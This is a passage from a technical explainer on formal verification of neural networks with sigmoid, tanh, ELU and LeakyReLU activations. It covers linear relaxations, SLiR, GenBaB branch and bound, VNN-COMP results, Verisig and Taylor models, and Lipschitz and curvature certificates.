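LeCates and Wu explain that adjusting lower lines can also improve an upper bound on the output, because a neuron with a negative weight contributes its lower line to that bound. α-CROWN therefore optimises separate slopes for the upper and lower bounds. In the example, both weights are positive, so the upper bound uses only chords and stays at 3 whatever the slopes of the lower lines. Proving y ≤ 2.5 for ReLU requires splitting a neuron's range.

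α-CROWN underlies both of the top two tools in the verification contests of 2024 and 2025. Support for curved functions is less even. Luna can bound sigmoid networks with fixed lines but can't yet optimise them.

*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a much coarser search for sigmoid and tanh. It adjusts two numbers for the whole network instead of one parameter per neuron. The first is the point where the search for each tangent starts, and the second is the factor that moves this point outwards until the tangent is valid. A general-purpose tuning program chooses both numbers afresh for each robustness query. The paper reports that this raised the lower bound on the output by 25% on average over the previous best method and proved some queries that had been unsolved. Two shared numbers can't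 suit every neuron, so a gain this large suggests that the usual tangents were far from the best ones.

### Sliding a line until it fits

Optimisation needs a family of valid lines for every function, and until recently experts had to derive each family by hand. Kern and colleagues replace this work with a single procedure, SLiR (short for "shifting-based linear relaxations"). Choose any slope m, and slide a line with that slope up until it just clears the function. The height it needs is

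b = the maximum of f(x) − mx for x from l to u,

and mx + b is then a valid upper line. The minimum of the same expression gives a lower line. Every slope produces a sound line, so an optimiser can change m freely without checking soundness again.

The maximum lies either at an end of the range or at a critical point, where the slope f′(x) equals m. For a function with a corner, the corner is also a candidate. The verifier computes f(x) − mx at these few points and takes the largest value. For the five functions, the points to add to l and u are:

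- **ReLU and LeakyReLU:** x = 0.
- **ELU:** x = 0, and x = ln(m) if m is positive.
- **Sigmoid:** x = ln(s/(1 − s)) with s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), for m above 0 and at most 1/4.
- **Tanh:** x = artanh(t) with t = ±√(1 − m), for m above 0 and at most 1.

Sigmoid has slope s(1 − s) where its value is s, so its slope equals m where s(1 − s) = m. Solving this quadratic equation for s gives two points, one on each side of zero. Tanh has slope 1 − t² where its value is t. For both functions, only points inside [l, u] count.

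For sigmoid on [−2, 2] with m = 0.1966, the critical points of f(x) − mx are −1 and 1. The expression equals 0.512 at −2, 0.466 at −1, 0.534 at 1 and 0.488 at 2. The largest value, 0.534, is the intercept of the upper bound, 0.197x + 0.534. This line is the tangent at 1 used to prove the exact maximum of the example network.

The formula for tanh in the paper's main text misprints artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, as arctan. The appendix derives the formula correctly, and implementers should use that version because the misprint would make the verifier unsound. For m = 0.42, the positive critical point is x = 1, but arctan gives 0.65. On [−2, 2], the resulting upper bound would fall below tanh at x = 1, where the line is at 0.72 and tanh is 0.76.

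A valid upper line is not useful if its slope m is too large or too small, because another valid line is lower over the whole range except perhaps at one end. SLiR therefore limits m to the slopes found on the upper edge of the function's convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the graph over [l, u]. For lower lines, it uses the lower edge. For an unstable ReLU, the lower edge has two segments with slopes 0 and 1, which are the usual limits for α.

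When a function has no formula for its critical points, SLiR first encloses the function between two piecewise-linear ones and then slides the line against the enclosure. This requires only a Lipschitz constant for the function. SLiR builds the enclosure from long segments because the optimiser has to check the ends of every segment at each step.

### What SLiR proved

Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on three handwritten-digit classifiers, each with six layers of 500 neurons. They tested robustness on 100 images with ε = 8/255. The table shows the number of images proved robust and the total run time, with SLiR using its exact formulas for the critical points.

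| | Sigmoid | Tanh | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, starting lines | 27 in 16.3 s | 10 in 18.5 s | unsupported |
| α-CROWN, optimised | 33 in 3,185 s | 20 in 3,579 s | unsupported |
| SLiR, starting lines | 29 in 205 s | 16 in 201 s | 62 in 200 s |
| SLiR, optimised | 33 in 4,966 s | 21 in 4,953 s | 64 in 4,730 s |

For sigmoid and tanh, SLiR's initial linear bounds are better than α-CROWN's, but optimisation removes nearly all of the difference. The final results are equal for sigmoid and differ by one image for tanh. SLiR takes 56% and 38% longer, respectively. Its clear advantage is that it supports ELU, which α-CROWN does not. It also needs less code, with 154 lines for the functions that both tools support, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

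Optimisation helped tanh most, doubling the number of images α-CROWN proved from 10 to 20. This was partly because the hand-made starting lines for tanh can be poor. In one case they enclosed an area of 7.48, compared with 4.54 for SLiR's lines. For ELU, the starting lines alone were enough to prove 62 images. Optimisation added only two more and took more than 20 times as long.

Using the piecewise-linear enclosure instead of the exact formulas reduced the sigmoid count from 33 to 31 and left the other two unchanged. The enclosure was also slower for all three functions, and more than doubled the time for tanh, to 11,364 seconds. A formula for the critical points is therefore worth deriving when one exists.

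The claim of up to 7.8 times more proved properties in the SLiR paper's abstract comes from LiSHT, a function outside the five compared here. LiSHT is defined as z·tanh(z), which decreases for negative z and increases for positive z. On a digit network with this function, SLiR proved 86 images robust, while the best earlier method in the comparison proved 11.

The networks in the table share a layout but have different weights, so their results don't rank the activation functions. The sigmoid and tanh networks come from an existing benchmark collection, and Kern and colleagues trained the ELU network themselves. The networks may also differ in how many of the 100 images are robust, so the ELU count of 64 could reflect a more robust network, tighter lines or both. To separate these causes, someone would have to train all the networks in the same way and search for counterexamples to the unproved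 queries.

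## What does splitting a neuron's range achieve for each function?

When two lines per neuron give too loose a bound, a verifier can split the range [l, u] of one neuron's pre-activation z at a point p and treat the inputs with z ≤ p and those with z ≥ p as separate cases. The range is shorter in each case, so the lines follow the function more closely. If the new bound proves the property in a case, that case is finished. Otherwise, the verifier splits it again. This method is called branch and bound, and the property is proved once every case is finished.

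### ReLU and LeakyReLU need one cut per neuron

With ReLU, the chords gave the example network an upper bound of 3, which is above the limit of 2.5. Cutting the range of z1 at zero produces two cases:

- If z1 ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0. The second neuron's chord gives y ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1, which is at most 2, so this case is settled.
- If z1 ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs z1. The bound becomes y ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1).

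All the remaining error comes from the second neuron. At (1, 1), z2 is 0, where ReLU is 0 but its chord is 1. Splitting z2 at zero as well leaves y = 2x1 on one side and y = x1 + x2 on the other. Neither exceeds 2, so the property holds. The proof needed three cases instead of all four sign combinations, because the case z1 ≤ 0 needed no second split. LeakyReLU needs the same splits, but its upper bound before the second split is 2.9 instead of 3.

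Cutting at zero makes ReLU and LeakyReLU linear on each side, so the neuron adds no further error and never needs another cut. With n unstable neurons, the search therefore ends after at most 2^n cases, and a verifier that bounds each fully split case exactly is complete. Cutting anywhere else works less well because the function's corner stays inside one of the pieces. For example, cutting [−2, 2] at 1 leaves ReLU's corner inside [−2, 1], where the chord is still 2/3 too high at zero.

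Exact bounds also require the verifier to use the conditions that define each case. Where z1 and z2 are both at least 0, the ReLU output is 2x1. Over the whole box, 2x1 goes down to −2, but inputs that satisfy both conditions never give less than 0. Since z1 and z2 can't be negative here, subtracting them can only lower the output:

y ≥ 2x1 − z1 − z2 = 2x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 0.

The amounts to subtract are Lagrange multipliers. Both are 1 here. In a larger network, the verifier searches for good values, as it does for the slopes of the lines.

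### Sigmoid, tanh and ELU keep some error

Splitting a neuron's range divides a curved function into two shorter curves. The table shows the largest vertical gap between each function and its chord before and after a split.

| Function | Range | Gap before | Cut at | Gap on the left | Gap on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | [−2, 2] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU | [−2, 2] | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
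| ELU | [−2, 2] | 0.612 | 0 | 0.205 | 0 |
| ELU | [−2, 0] | 0.205 | −1 | 0.029 | 0.078 |
| Sigmoid | [0, 2] | 0.041 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| Tanh | [0, 1] | 0.082 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

On short ranges, halving the width divides the gap by about four. The error therefore shrinks quickly, but it never reaches zero.

Cutting ELU's range [−2, 2] at zero makes the positive side exact, so that side needs no further splitting, but leaves a gap of 0.205 on the negative side. Cutting at −0.4 instead leaves gaps of 0.103 and 0.059. This halves the largest gap, but neither side is exact.

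The error that remains after a split does not affect the result if it occurs away from the inputs that determine whether the property holds. In the example network with ELU, splitting both neurons' ranges at zero lowers the upper bound on the output from 2.568 to 2, the exact maximum. The approximation of ELU is still inexact on the negative side, but the output is largest at inputs where the chord touches the curve.

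Splitting also helps in the sigmoid network whose output is 7h2 − h1. The best lines gave a lower bound of 0.307, and the true minimum is 0.334. The whole difference came from the gap between h1 and its upper line at z1 = 0. Splitting the range of z1 there lets the new lines touch the curve, and the bound becomes exact in both cases.

### Why the search may never end

Suppose we want to prove that the output sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 2. This is true, since the output equals 1 for every x.

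Bounding each neuron with its own line gives 1.041 at best, because the two lines can't follow both curves at once. The excess over 1 is exactly sigmoid's gap on [0, 2]. If the verifier cuts both neurons at x = 1, the bounds on the two halves become 1.007 and 1.012. More cuts bring the bounds closer to 1, but every piece has some width and so some gap, which means the search never proves the property even though it is true.

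With a limit of 1.001, eight equal pieces are enough, since the gap on each is below 0.001. The same reasoning applies to larger networks. As the neurons' ranges shrink, so do the errors of their lines, and later layers can magnify these errors only by a finite factor. If the true output stays below the limit by some positive margin, the total error eventually falls below that margin in every case, provided that the search uses each case's conditions and doesn't neglect any neuron forever.

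Splitting also detects any violation by a positive amount. All inputs in a small enough case have nearly the same output, so testing one input from each case eventually finds a counterexample. The search can run forever only if the extreme output exactly equals the limit, and the promise gap in robust verification also excludes such ties. ReLU and LeakyReLU networks don't have this problem, because their bounds become exact after finitely many splits.

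A positive margin guarantees that splitting eventually finishes, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. A margin ten times smaller requires about three times as many pieces for one curved neuron. If n neurons need to be split independently, the number of cases can grow by a factor of about 3^n.

### How GenBaB chooses a neuron and a cutting point

Zero is the obvious place to cut a ReLU neuron, but a curved neuron can be cut anywhere. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, developed GenBaB to make this choice for any activation function, and for operations such as multiplication. It works as follows:

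1. Compute a lower bound on the score difference with linear relaxations. If it is above zero, the property holds and no cuts are necessary.
2. Otherwise, put the query into a pool of open cases. Each case records a lower and an upper limit for every neuron.
3. Take a case from the pool. Look up a cutting point for each candidate neuron, estimate the bounds that the cut would give, and choose a neuron with a good estimated improvement.
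4. Cut that neuron's range and compute a proper bound for each of the two new cases, using Lagrange multipliers for their conditions. To save time, leave the other neurons' ranges unchanged.
5. Drop every new case whose bound is above zero and return the others to the pool. Stop when the pool is empty or time runs out.

A graphics processor handles many cases at once.

The estimate in step 3 has to be quick because computing full bounds for every candidate would take too long. Cutting a neuron changes only the lines of the activation function that follows it, so GenBaB can reuse its stored formulas for the later layers. Inserting the new lines into these formulas gives a formula in the candidate's pre-activation. GenBaB then replaces the pre-activation with a linear formula in the network's inputs, saved during step 1, and evaluates the result using the limits of the box. This skips all the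 layers between the inputs and the candidate. Shi and colleagues call the score "Bound Propagation with Shortcuts" (BBPS). An older score for ReLU networks, BaBSR, stops before the shortcut and drops the terms that still contain the pre-activation.

The best neuron to split depends on the inputs as well as the output weights. For the output 7h2 − h1, splitting z1 raises the lower bound from 0.307 to 0.334, while splitting z2 at zero leaves it unchanged, even though the second neuron has seven times the weight of the first. Splitting z2 doesn't help because the lower line of h2 already touches the curve at the input where the output is smallest.

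GenBaB chooses where to split a neuron's range using a table it builds before verification. For each range [l, u] between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, it tries many points p and keeps the one with the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on [l, p] and [p, u]. During verification, it uses the entry for the nearest range, or the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. Building the table took 49 seconds for sigmoid and 55 for tanh, and GenBaB then reused the table for every query on that network.

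For sigmoid on [−1, 3], the same criterion, with the least-area lines on each piece, gives these results:

| Cut | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| None | 0.481 |
| At zero | 0.281 |
| At the midpoint, 1 | 0.096 |
| At the best point, about 1.35 | 0.080 |

Splitting at zero works poorly here because it leaves the long curved stretch from 0 to 3 in one piece. The midpoint does almost as well as the best point. On a symmetric range such as [−2, 2], zero and the midpoint are the same. A rule that always splits at zero would also fail after the first split, since neither half has zero in its interior.

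### How much GenBaB's choices help

Shi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several activation functions, including two not compared here, sine and GeLU. GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The researchers tested robustness with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per query. They kept only queries that plain CROWN couldn't prove and for which an attack found no counterexample.

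The table gives the number proved out of 100 for networks with four layers of 100 neurons. All four columns use optimised lines.

| | No cuts | BaBSR score, midpoint | BBPS score, midpoint | BBPS score, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

For sigmoid and tanh, choosing which neuron to split matters far more than choosing where to split it. Over the four sigmoid networks in the experiment, BBPS raised the number of proofs from 138 to 193, and the table of cutting points added three more. Over the two tanh networks, the table added one. These small gains are consistent with the small difference between the midpoint and the best point on [−1, 3]. The table was more useful for GeLU, where it added 17 proofs over three networks.

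The experiments don't include a rule that always cuts at zero, so they can't confirm that such a rule does poorly on lopsided ranges. They also don't include ELU. ELU is linear above zero, so a neuron restricted to that side never needs another cut, which might make zero a better place to cut than the area criterion suggests.

Splitting helped less on existing networks for handwritten digits. GenBaB proved more images robust than the same verifier without splitting on six of eight sigmoid and tanh networks, but the gains were at most nine images out of 100. On a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, it proved 62 of the 92 images that had withstood an attack, with or without splitting. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to help much, possibly because these networks had not been trained for robustness.

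An earlier method based on Marabou reportedly produced 96 proofs on that network. An attack found counterexamples for eight of the 100 images, so at least four of those proofs must be wrong if both experiments used the same images and settings. Shi and colleagues also consider the figure of 96 not fully valid.

### Non-ReLU functions in the 2026 competition

GenBaB is now part of αβ-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues list the same benchmarks with sigmoid or LeakyReLU as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), so the selection of activation functions in these benchmarks didn't broaden in a year. The 2026 list covers 25 of the 30 benchmarks, and any of the other five could use tanh or ELU.

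The table gives the number of queries solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second overall, is a verifier that its developers wrote with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A dash means the results for that benchmark don't include the tool.

| Benchmark | Functions listed | Queries | αβ-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
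| Distribution shift | ReLU, sigmoid | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 61 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | ReLU, sigmoid | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 26 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | ReLU, sigmoid, trigonometric | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 | 17 |
| Yolo (object detection) | ReLU, sigmoid | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 | 8 |
| Collins Aerospace | LeakyReLU, squaring | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | – | – |

Some other tools did well on only one of the four benchmarks listed with sigmoid. For example, n2v solved all 72 distribution-shift queries but only 37 of the 194 from NN4Sys. Bright, which supports only ReLU, entered none of the five benchmarks.

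The Yolo row may not belong in a comparison of sigmoid networks, because sigmoid doesn't appear in the benchmark's own description. The organisers' list gives Yolo between 1 and 308 inputs, the same as NN4Sys, but according to the description its inputs are colour images of 52 × 52 pixels. The list's Yolo entry therefore looks partly copied from the NN4Sys one.

SuperSimple uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound, so comparing it with αβ-CROWN gives a rough idea of what splitting contributes. On the four benchmarks listed with sigmoid, SuperSimple proved 104 properties and αβ-CROWN proved 386. Splitting can't account for the whole difference, because αβ-CROWN also uses other techniques and ran on a GPU, while SuperSimple ran on CPUs.

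Many of the useful cuts may also have been on ReLU neurons, because all four benchmarks mix ReLU with sigmoid. In ml4acopf, the network that predicts how to run the power grid uses only ReLU, and the sigmoid and trigonometric functions are in the part that checks its predictions. Shi and colleagues tested an earlier version with 22 queries that might be provable. They proved 16 without cuts, 21 with cuts on ReLU neurons alone, and all 22 with cuts on all nonlinear functions.

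The tools also differ in what they split. The αβ-CROWN team reports using branch and bound on general nonlinear functions. PyRAT's developers mention splitting on ReLU neurons and on the network's inputs, which would mean that sigmoid neurons benefit only indirectly.

The LeakyReLU results contain no proofs. All six Collins Aerospace properties were false, and the tools solved them by finding counterexamples, which requires running the network but not bounding its activation function.

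## What does differentiability add?

Verification doesn't require a differentiable activation function, since exact methods can handle ReLU and LeakyReLU, which have no derivative at zero. Differentiability makes some other methods possible, though several of these also work for ReLU after small changes.

### A neuron as a differential equation

In Verisig, Ivanov and colleagues use the formula for sigmoid's slope, s(1 − s) where its value is s, to describe a sigmoid network without exponentials. For a neuron with pre-activation z, let g(t) = sigmoid(zt), where t is an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1. Then

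g′ = z·g·(1 − g), with g(0) = 1/2,

and g(1) is the neuron's output. If z = 2, for example, g starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.881 at t = 1. The matching equation for tanh is g′ = z(1 − g²), with g(0) = 0.

Verisig turns the network into a hybrid system, which can switch between sets of differential equations, called modes. Each hidden layer gets one mode, in which all its neurons evolve together from t = 0 to t = 1. Verisig then computes the next layer's pre-activations from the values reached, resets every g to 1/2, and starts the next mode. Existing tools for hybrid systems can compute which values the variables may reach.

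The same trick would work for ReLU, although the Verisig paper doesn't propose it. If g(0) = 0, and g′ = z for positive z and 0 otherwise, then g(1) = max(0, z). For ELU, g′ would be z for positive z and z(g + 1) otherwise. But an unstable neuron then has two possible equations, so a layer with n such neurons may need 2^n modes, as in exact case splitting. Sigmoid and tanh avoid this because one equation covers every z.

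### What Verisig verified, and what came later

Ivanov and colleagues wanted to verify neural network controllers, whose output changes the physical system and so affects the network's next input. This is harder than answering a robustness query, which needs only one pass through the network.

Their first case was Mountain Car, a standard exercise where a weak car must gain momentum on one slope to climb the opposite one. The controller had two layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. The researchers divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car always reaches the top with a score of at least 90. Each proof took between 465 and 1,424 seconds. The proof failed for the last interval, as it should have, because a simulation from the interval's far end scored only 88.

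In the second case, a quadrotor with a tanh controller had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path. Verisig proved this for all 16 starting regions, taking 647 to 3,534 seconds for each.

Later tools are much faster. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, compared their own tool with Verisig 2.0, the successor to Verisig, and five others. Two of their tasks use starting regions from the original Verisig experiments:

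| Task | Verisig | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR-Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, one starting region | 1,837 s | 961 s | 13 s |
| Mountain Car, positions −0.53 to −0.50 | 694 s | 70 s | 3 s |

The results in the first column come from a different computer, and the Mountain Car target also changed, so only the last two columns are directly comparable. On a 12-variable quadrotor model with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, POLAR-Express finished in about 530 seconds, and none of the other tools produced a usable result.

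Tight bounds on the network alone were not enough for these tasks. αβ-CROWN combined with Flow*, the hybrid-system tool behind Verisig, gave no answer for the quadrotor after 10,854 seconds. That combination passes only the range of each variable from one control step to the next, so it loses information about how the variables depend on each other.

For single networks, Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig with a mixed-integer program that replaced each sigmoid with about 100 linear pieces. The mixed-integer program was faster on small or shallow networks, but its run time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

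### Taylor models

POLAR-Express and Flow* both use Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function on a given box consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, called the remainder, such that the function's value at every point x in the box lies in p(x) + I. Weighted sums of Taylor models are easy to compute. To carry a Taylor model through an activation function, the tools substitute its polynomial into one that approximates the activation function, and move terms above a chosen degree into the remainder.

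Near zero, the Taylor expansion of sigmoid is

sigmoid(z) = 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + remainder.

The expansion has no z⁴ term, so the fifth derivative bounds the remainder. Its absolute value never exceeds 1/4, so the remainder is at most |z|⁵/480, which is no more than 0.0021 on [−1, 1]. At z = 1, the polynomial gives 0.7292 and sigmoid gives 0.7311, an actual error of 0.0019.

In the example network, adding the two neurons gives

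y = 1 + x1/2 − (x1³ + 3·x1·x2²)/24, with an error of at most 0.133.

The resulting upper bound of 1.592 is tighter than the interval bound of 1.762 but looser than the linear bound of 1.462, which is exact. If each input ranges only over [−0.5, 0.5], the Taylor bound is 1.249 and the exact maximum is 1.245. Taylor models at zero are therefore most useful on short ranges. Beyond |z| = π the series diverges, so adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse.

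This method fails when the range contains a corner, because the remainder formula assumes that the derivatives exist over the whole range. For example, expanding ReLU at z = 1 gives the polynomial z. ReLU's higher derivatives there are all zero, which would suggest a remainder of zero, but at z = −1 the polynomial equals −1 and ReLU equals 0. Verisig 2.0 and RINO, another tool in the comparison, accept only differentiable activation functions.

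POLAR-Express can instead use Bernstein polynomials, which only require the function to be continuous. It computes them from the function's values at equally spaced points. For ReLU on [−1, 1], the values 0, 0 and 1 at −1, 0 and 1 give the polynomial (z + 1)²/4. Because ReLU is convex, this polynomial never falls below it. The largest gap is 1/4, at z = 0, so lowering the polynomial by 1/8 leaves a remainder of ±1/8.

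The table shows how quickly the remainder shrinks on a shorter range. Each entry is half the remainder's width.

| Range of z | Sigmoid, degree 3 | Tanh, degree 3 | ELU, degree 1 | ReLU, degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.0021 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.00000002 | 0.0000013 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Making the range ten times shorter divides the error by 100,000 for sigmoid and tanh, by 100 for ELU and by only 10 for ReLU. For ELU (with scale 1, as in the rest of this section), a Taylor expansion across zero stops at degree 1 because the second derivative jumps at zero.

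However, smoothness did not make the computation faster. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested ReLU, sigmoid and tanh controllers with the same layout on six small tasks. On one thread, POLAR-Express took 2 to 30 times as long to process the sigmoid networks as the ReLU networks. The networks have different weights, but a likely reason for the slowdown is that stable ReLU neurons need no approximation.

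Also, the most accurate approximation of one neuron is not always the best for the network. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two polynomial approximations of sigmoid, where the one with the larger error gives a smaller remainder after composition. Their figures of about ±0.047 and ±0.025 exaggerate the effect, because recalculating the first gives about ±0.026.

### A robustness radius from the Lipschitz constant

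Another use of slopes is to calculate directly how far an input can move before the label might change. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the correct label's score minus another label's score. If L is a Lipschitz constant of m, then moving the input a distance r from the reference input c lowers the margin by at most L·r. The margin therefore stays positive as long as

r < m(c)/L.

When there are several other labels, the smallest of these radii applies. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) start from this formula in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*.

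In the example network, the margin is 2.5 − y, which equals 2.5 at the reference input for every function except sigmoid. A radius above 1 covers the whole box. The simplest value for L is the product of the layers' magnification factors. Each of the two linear layers can double the largest change in any coordinate, so L = 4 and the radius is only 2.5/4 = 0.625.

A more careful calculation uses the average slope of f between two points. If the inputs change by d1 and d2, the output changes by

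D1(d1 + d2) + D2(d1 − d2) = (D1 + D2)d1 + (D1 − D2)d2,

where D1 and D2 are the average slopes of the two neurons. Both lie between 0 and 1. If neither input changes by more than r, the output changes by at most 2·max(D1, D2)·r, so L = 2 and the radius is 1.25. This proves y ≤ 2.5 for ReLU, LeakyReLU, ELU and tanh without splitting any neuron, although the linear bounds were too loose for the first three. For sigmoid, the margin is 1.5, L is 1/2 and the radius is 3.

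The proof must consider both slopes together, because bounding D1 + D2 and D1 − D2 separately gives L = 3, which is too large. In a bigger network, finding the worst combination of slopes becomes a search problem, and *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general.

### Slope limits also cover ReLU

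The calculation above used average slopes between two points, which exist even if the points lie on opposite sides of a corner. *LipSDP*, introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also uses the activation function's average slopes and assumes only that they all lie between two numbers. According to *ECLipsE* (2024), the limits 0 and 1 hold for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and exponential linear functions.

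If a neuron's pre-activation changes by Δz and its output by Δh, these limits mean that

Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight and adds the results. It then uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, to find the weights that give the smallest provable Lipschitz constant.

A network with one input x and output f(x) + f(−x) shows how this works. Let the input change by d and the two neurons' outputs by a and b. Then

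d² − (a + b)² = 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b) + (d − a + b)².

The first two terms on the right are the neurons' inequalities with weight 2, and the last is a square, so none of the three is negative. The output therefore never changes by more than the input does, and L = 1. Multiplying the layers' factors for Euclidean distance would give 2.

With ReLU, the output is |x| and L = 1 is exact. With sigmoid or tanh, the output is constant, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0. Slope limits can't show this because they reduce the function to two numbers.

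LipSDP does not require a smooth activation function, though some descriptions of it suggest otherwise. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) both describe activation functions as gradients of convex functions, but ReLU also meets this condition because it is the derivative of max(0, z)²/2.

The main drawback of LipSDP is the amount of computation it requires. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports severe difficulties with deep and wide networks, for which the product of layer factors is looser but much easier to compute.

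Methods that differentiate the network layer by layer can also handle ReLU. At its corner, they can use a generalised derivative that contains every slope from 0 to 1. On a small box, only unstable neurons need this range, because a stable neuron's slope is exactly 0 or 1. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, mention several methods that bound slopes locally. One of them, from 2022, adds bound propagation and branch and bound, and comes close to the precision of mixed-integer programming.

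### Curvature certificates

A Lipschitz constant has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere, even if the network is nearly flat around the reference input. A curvature certificate starts from the slope at the reference input and limits how quickly it can change. If the gradient of the margin has length G at c, and K is a Lipschitz constant of that gradient, then

m(x) ≥ m(c) − G·r − K·r²/2.

The right side reaches zero at

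r = (√(G² + 2K·m(c)) − G)/K.

At x = 2, the margin sigmoid(x) − 0.7 is 0.181 and its slope is 0.105. Sigmoid's steepest slope is 0.25, so the Lipschitz radius is 0.181/0.25 = 0.72. Its slope changes at a rate of at most 0.096, and combining this bound with the slope at x = 2 gives a curvature radius of 1.13. The margin actually reaches zero at a distance of 1.15.

This doesn't work for ReLU. With the margin 0.5 − ReLU(x) at x = −0.1, the slope is 0, and the second derivative is 0 wherever it exists. K = 0 would imply that the margin stays positive at any distance, but it reaches zero at a distance of 0.6. No finite K is valid because the slope jumps at the corner. The Lipschitz radius of 0.5 is still correct, since it is less than 0.6.

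| | Slope | Largest rate of change of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 to 1 | unlimited, because of the corner |
| LeakyReLU (slope 0.1) | 0.1 to 1 | unlimited, because of the corner |
| ELU (scale 1) | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 0.25 | 0.096 |
| Tanh | 0 to 1 | 0.770 |

ELU is the borderline case because it has no second derivative at zero. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use the matrix of second derivatives, so their analysis doesn't directly apply to ELU. Entesari and colleagues require only a Lipschitz continuous gradient and note that their method covers ELU. They define ELU with a general scale α, but the claim holds only for α = 1, because ELU has a corner at zero for any other α.

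### How well curvature works in practice

Singla and Feizi compared their certificate with CROWN on sigmoid networks for handwritten digits, with 1,024 neurons per layer. The table gives the average Euclidean distance at which each method proved robustness. "Penalty" means that training also penalised a bound on the curvature.

| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 0.284 | 0.485 |
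| 2 | penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | ordinary | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 3 | penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | ordinary | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 4 | penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

Without the penalty, curvature certificates become almost useless in deeper networks because the bound on K multiplies the layers' factors together. These radii are also Euclidean, while the robustness query used here covers a box around the image. For a 784-pixel image, the box's corners are 28 times as far from the center as its faces, so a Euclidean radius of 1.078 covers only a box with ε of about 0.039.

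With stronger penalties, the method found the exact distance to the decision boundary for 44% of test images on a two-layer network and 20% on a four-layer one. Singla and Feizi contrast this with ReLU verification, which is NP-complete. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because exact verification is NP-hard for sigmoid too, and their method gives exact distances only for images that pass a certain check.

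Curvature can also be used to prove that a counterexample exists without finding one. Entesari and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-10 network and showed that between 47.16% and 49.74% of test images are correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean distance of 36/255. An ordinary attack gave a tighter upper limit of 48.46%, so these proofs did not narrow the range in this case.

Singla and Feizi also tested smoothness by itself and found that it did not improve certified accuracy. They trained digit classifiers with CROWN-IBP, using either ReLU or softplus, ln(1 + e^z), a smooth function that resembles ReLU. At a Euclidean distance of 1.58, the two-layer ReLU network had a certified accuracy of 44.96% and the softplus network 42.36%. ReLU was also slightly ahead with three and four layers. When they instead trained the two-layer softplus network with their curvature method, which uses this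 smoothness, its certified accuracy rose to 69.79%.

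## Does an invertible activation function help?

The methods described so far start from the box of allowed inputs and work towards the output. Backward analysis starts from the outputs that violate the property and computes their preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to them. If the preimage doesn't overlap the box, the property holds.

An invertible activation function makes it easy to go backwards through one neuron, but it helps less with a whole network. Sigmoid has a simple inverse, but sigmoid networks are much harder to analyse backwards than ReLU networks, whose preimages can be computed exactly even though ReLU has no inverse.

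### Going backwards through one neuron

The table gives the pre-activation z that produces a given output y.

| | z for output y | Possible outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU (slope 0.1) | y if y > 0, otherwise 10y | all reals | y ≤ −0.05 means z ≤ −0.5 |
| ELU (scale 1) | y if y > 0, otherwise ln(y + 1) | above −1 | y ≤ −0.5 means z ≤ −0.693 |
| Sigmoid | ln(y/(1 − y)) | between 0 and 1 | y ≥ 0.9 means z ≥ 2.197 |
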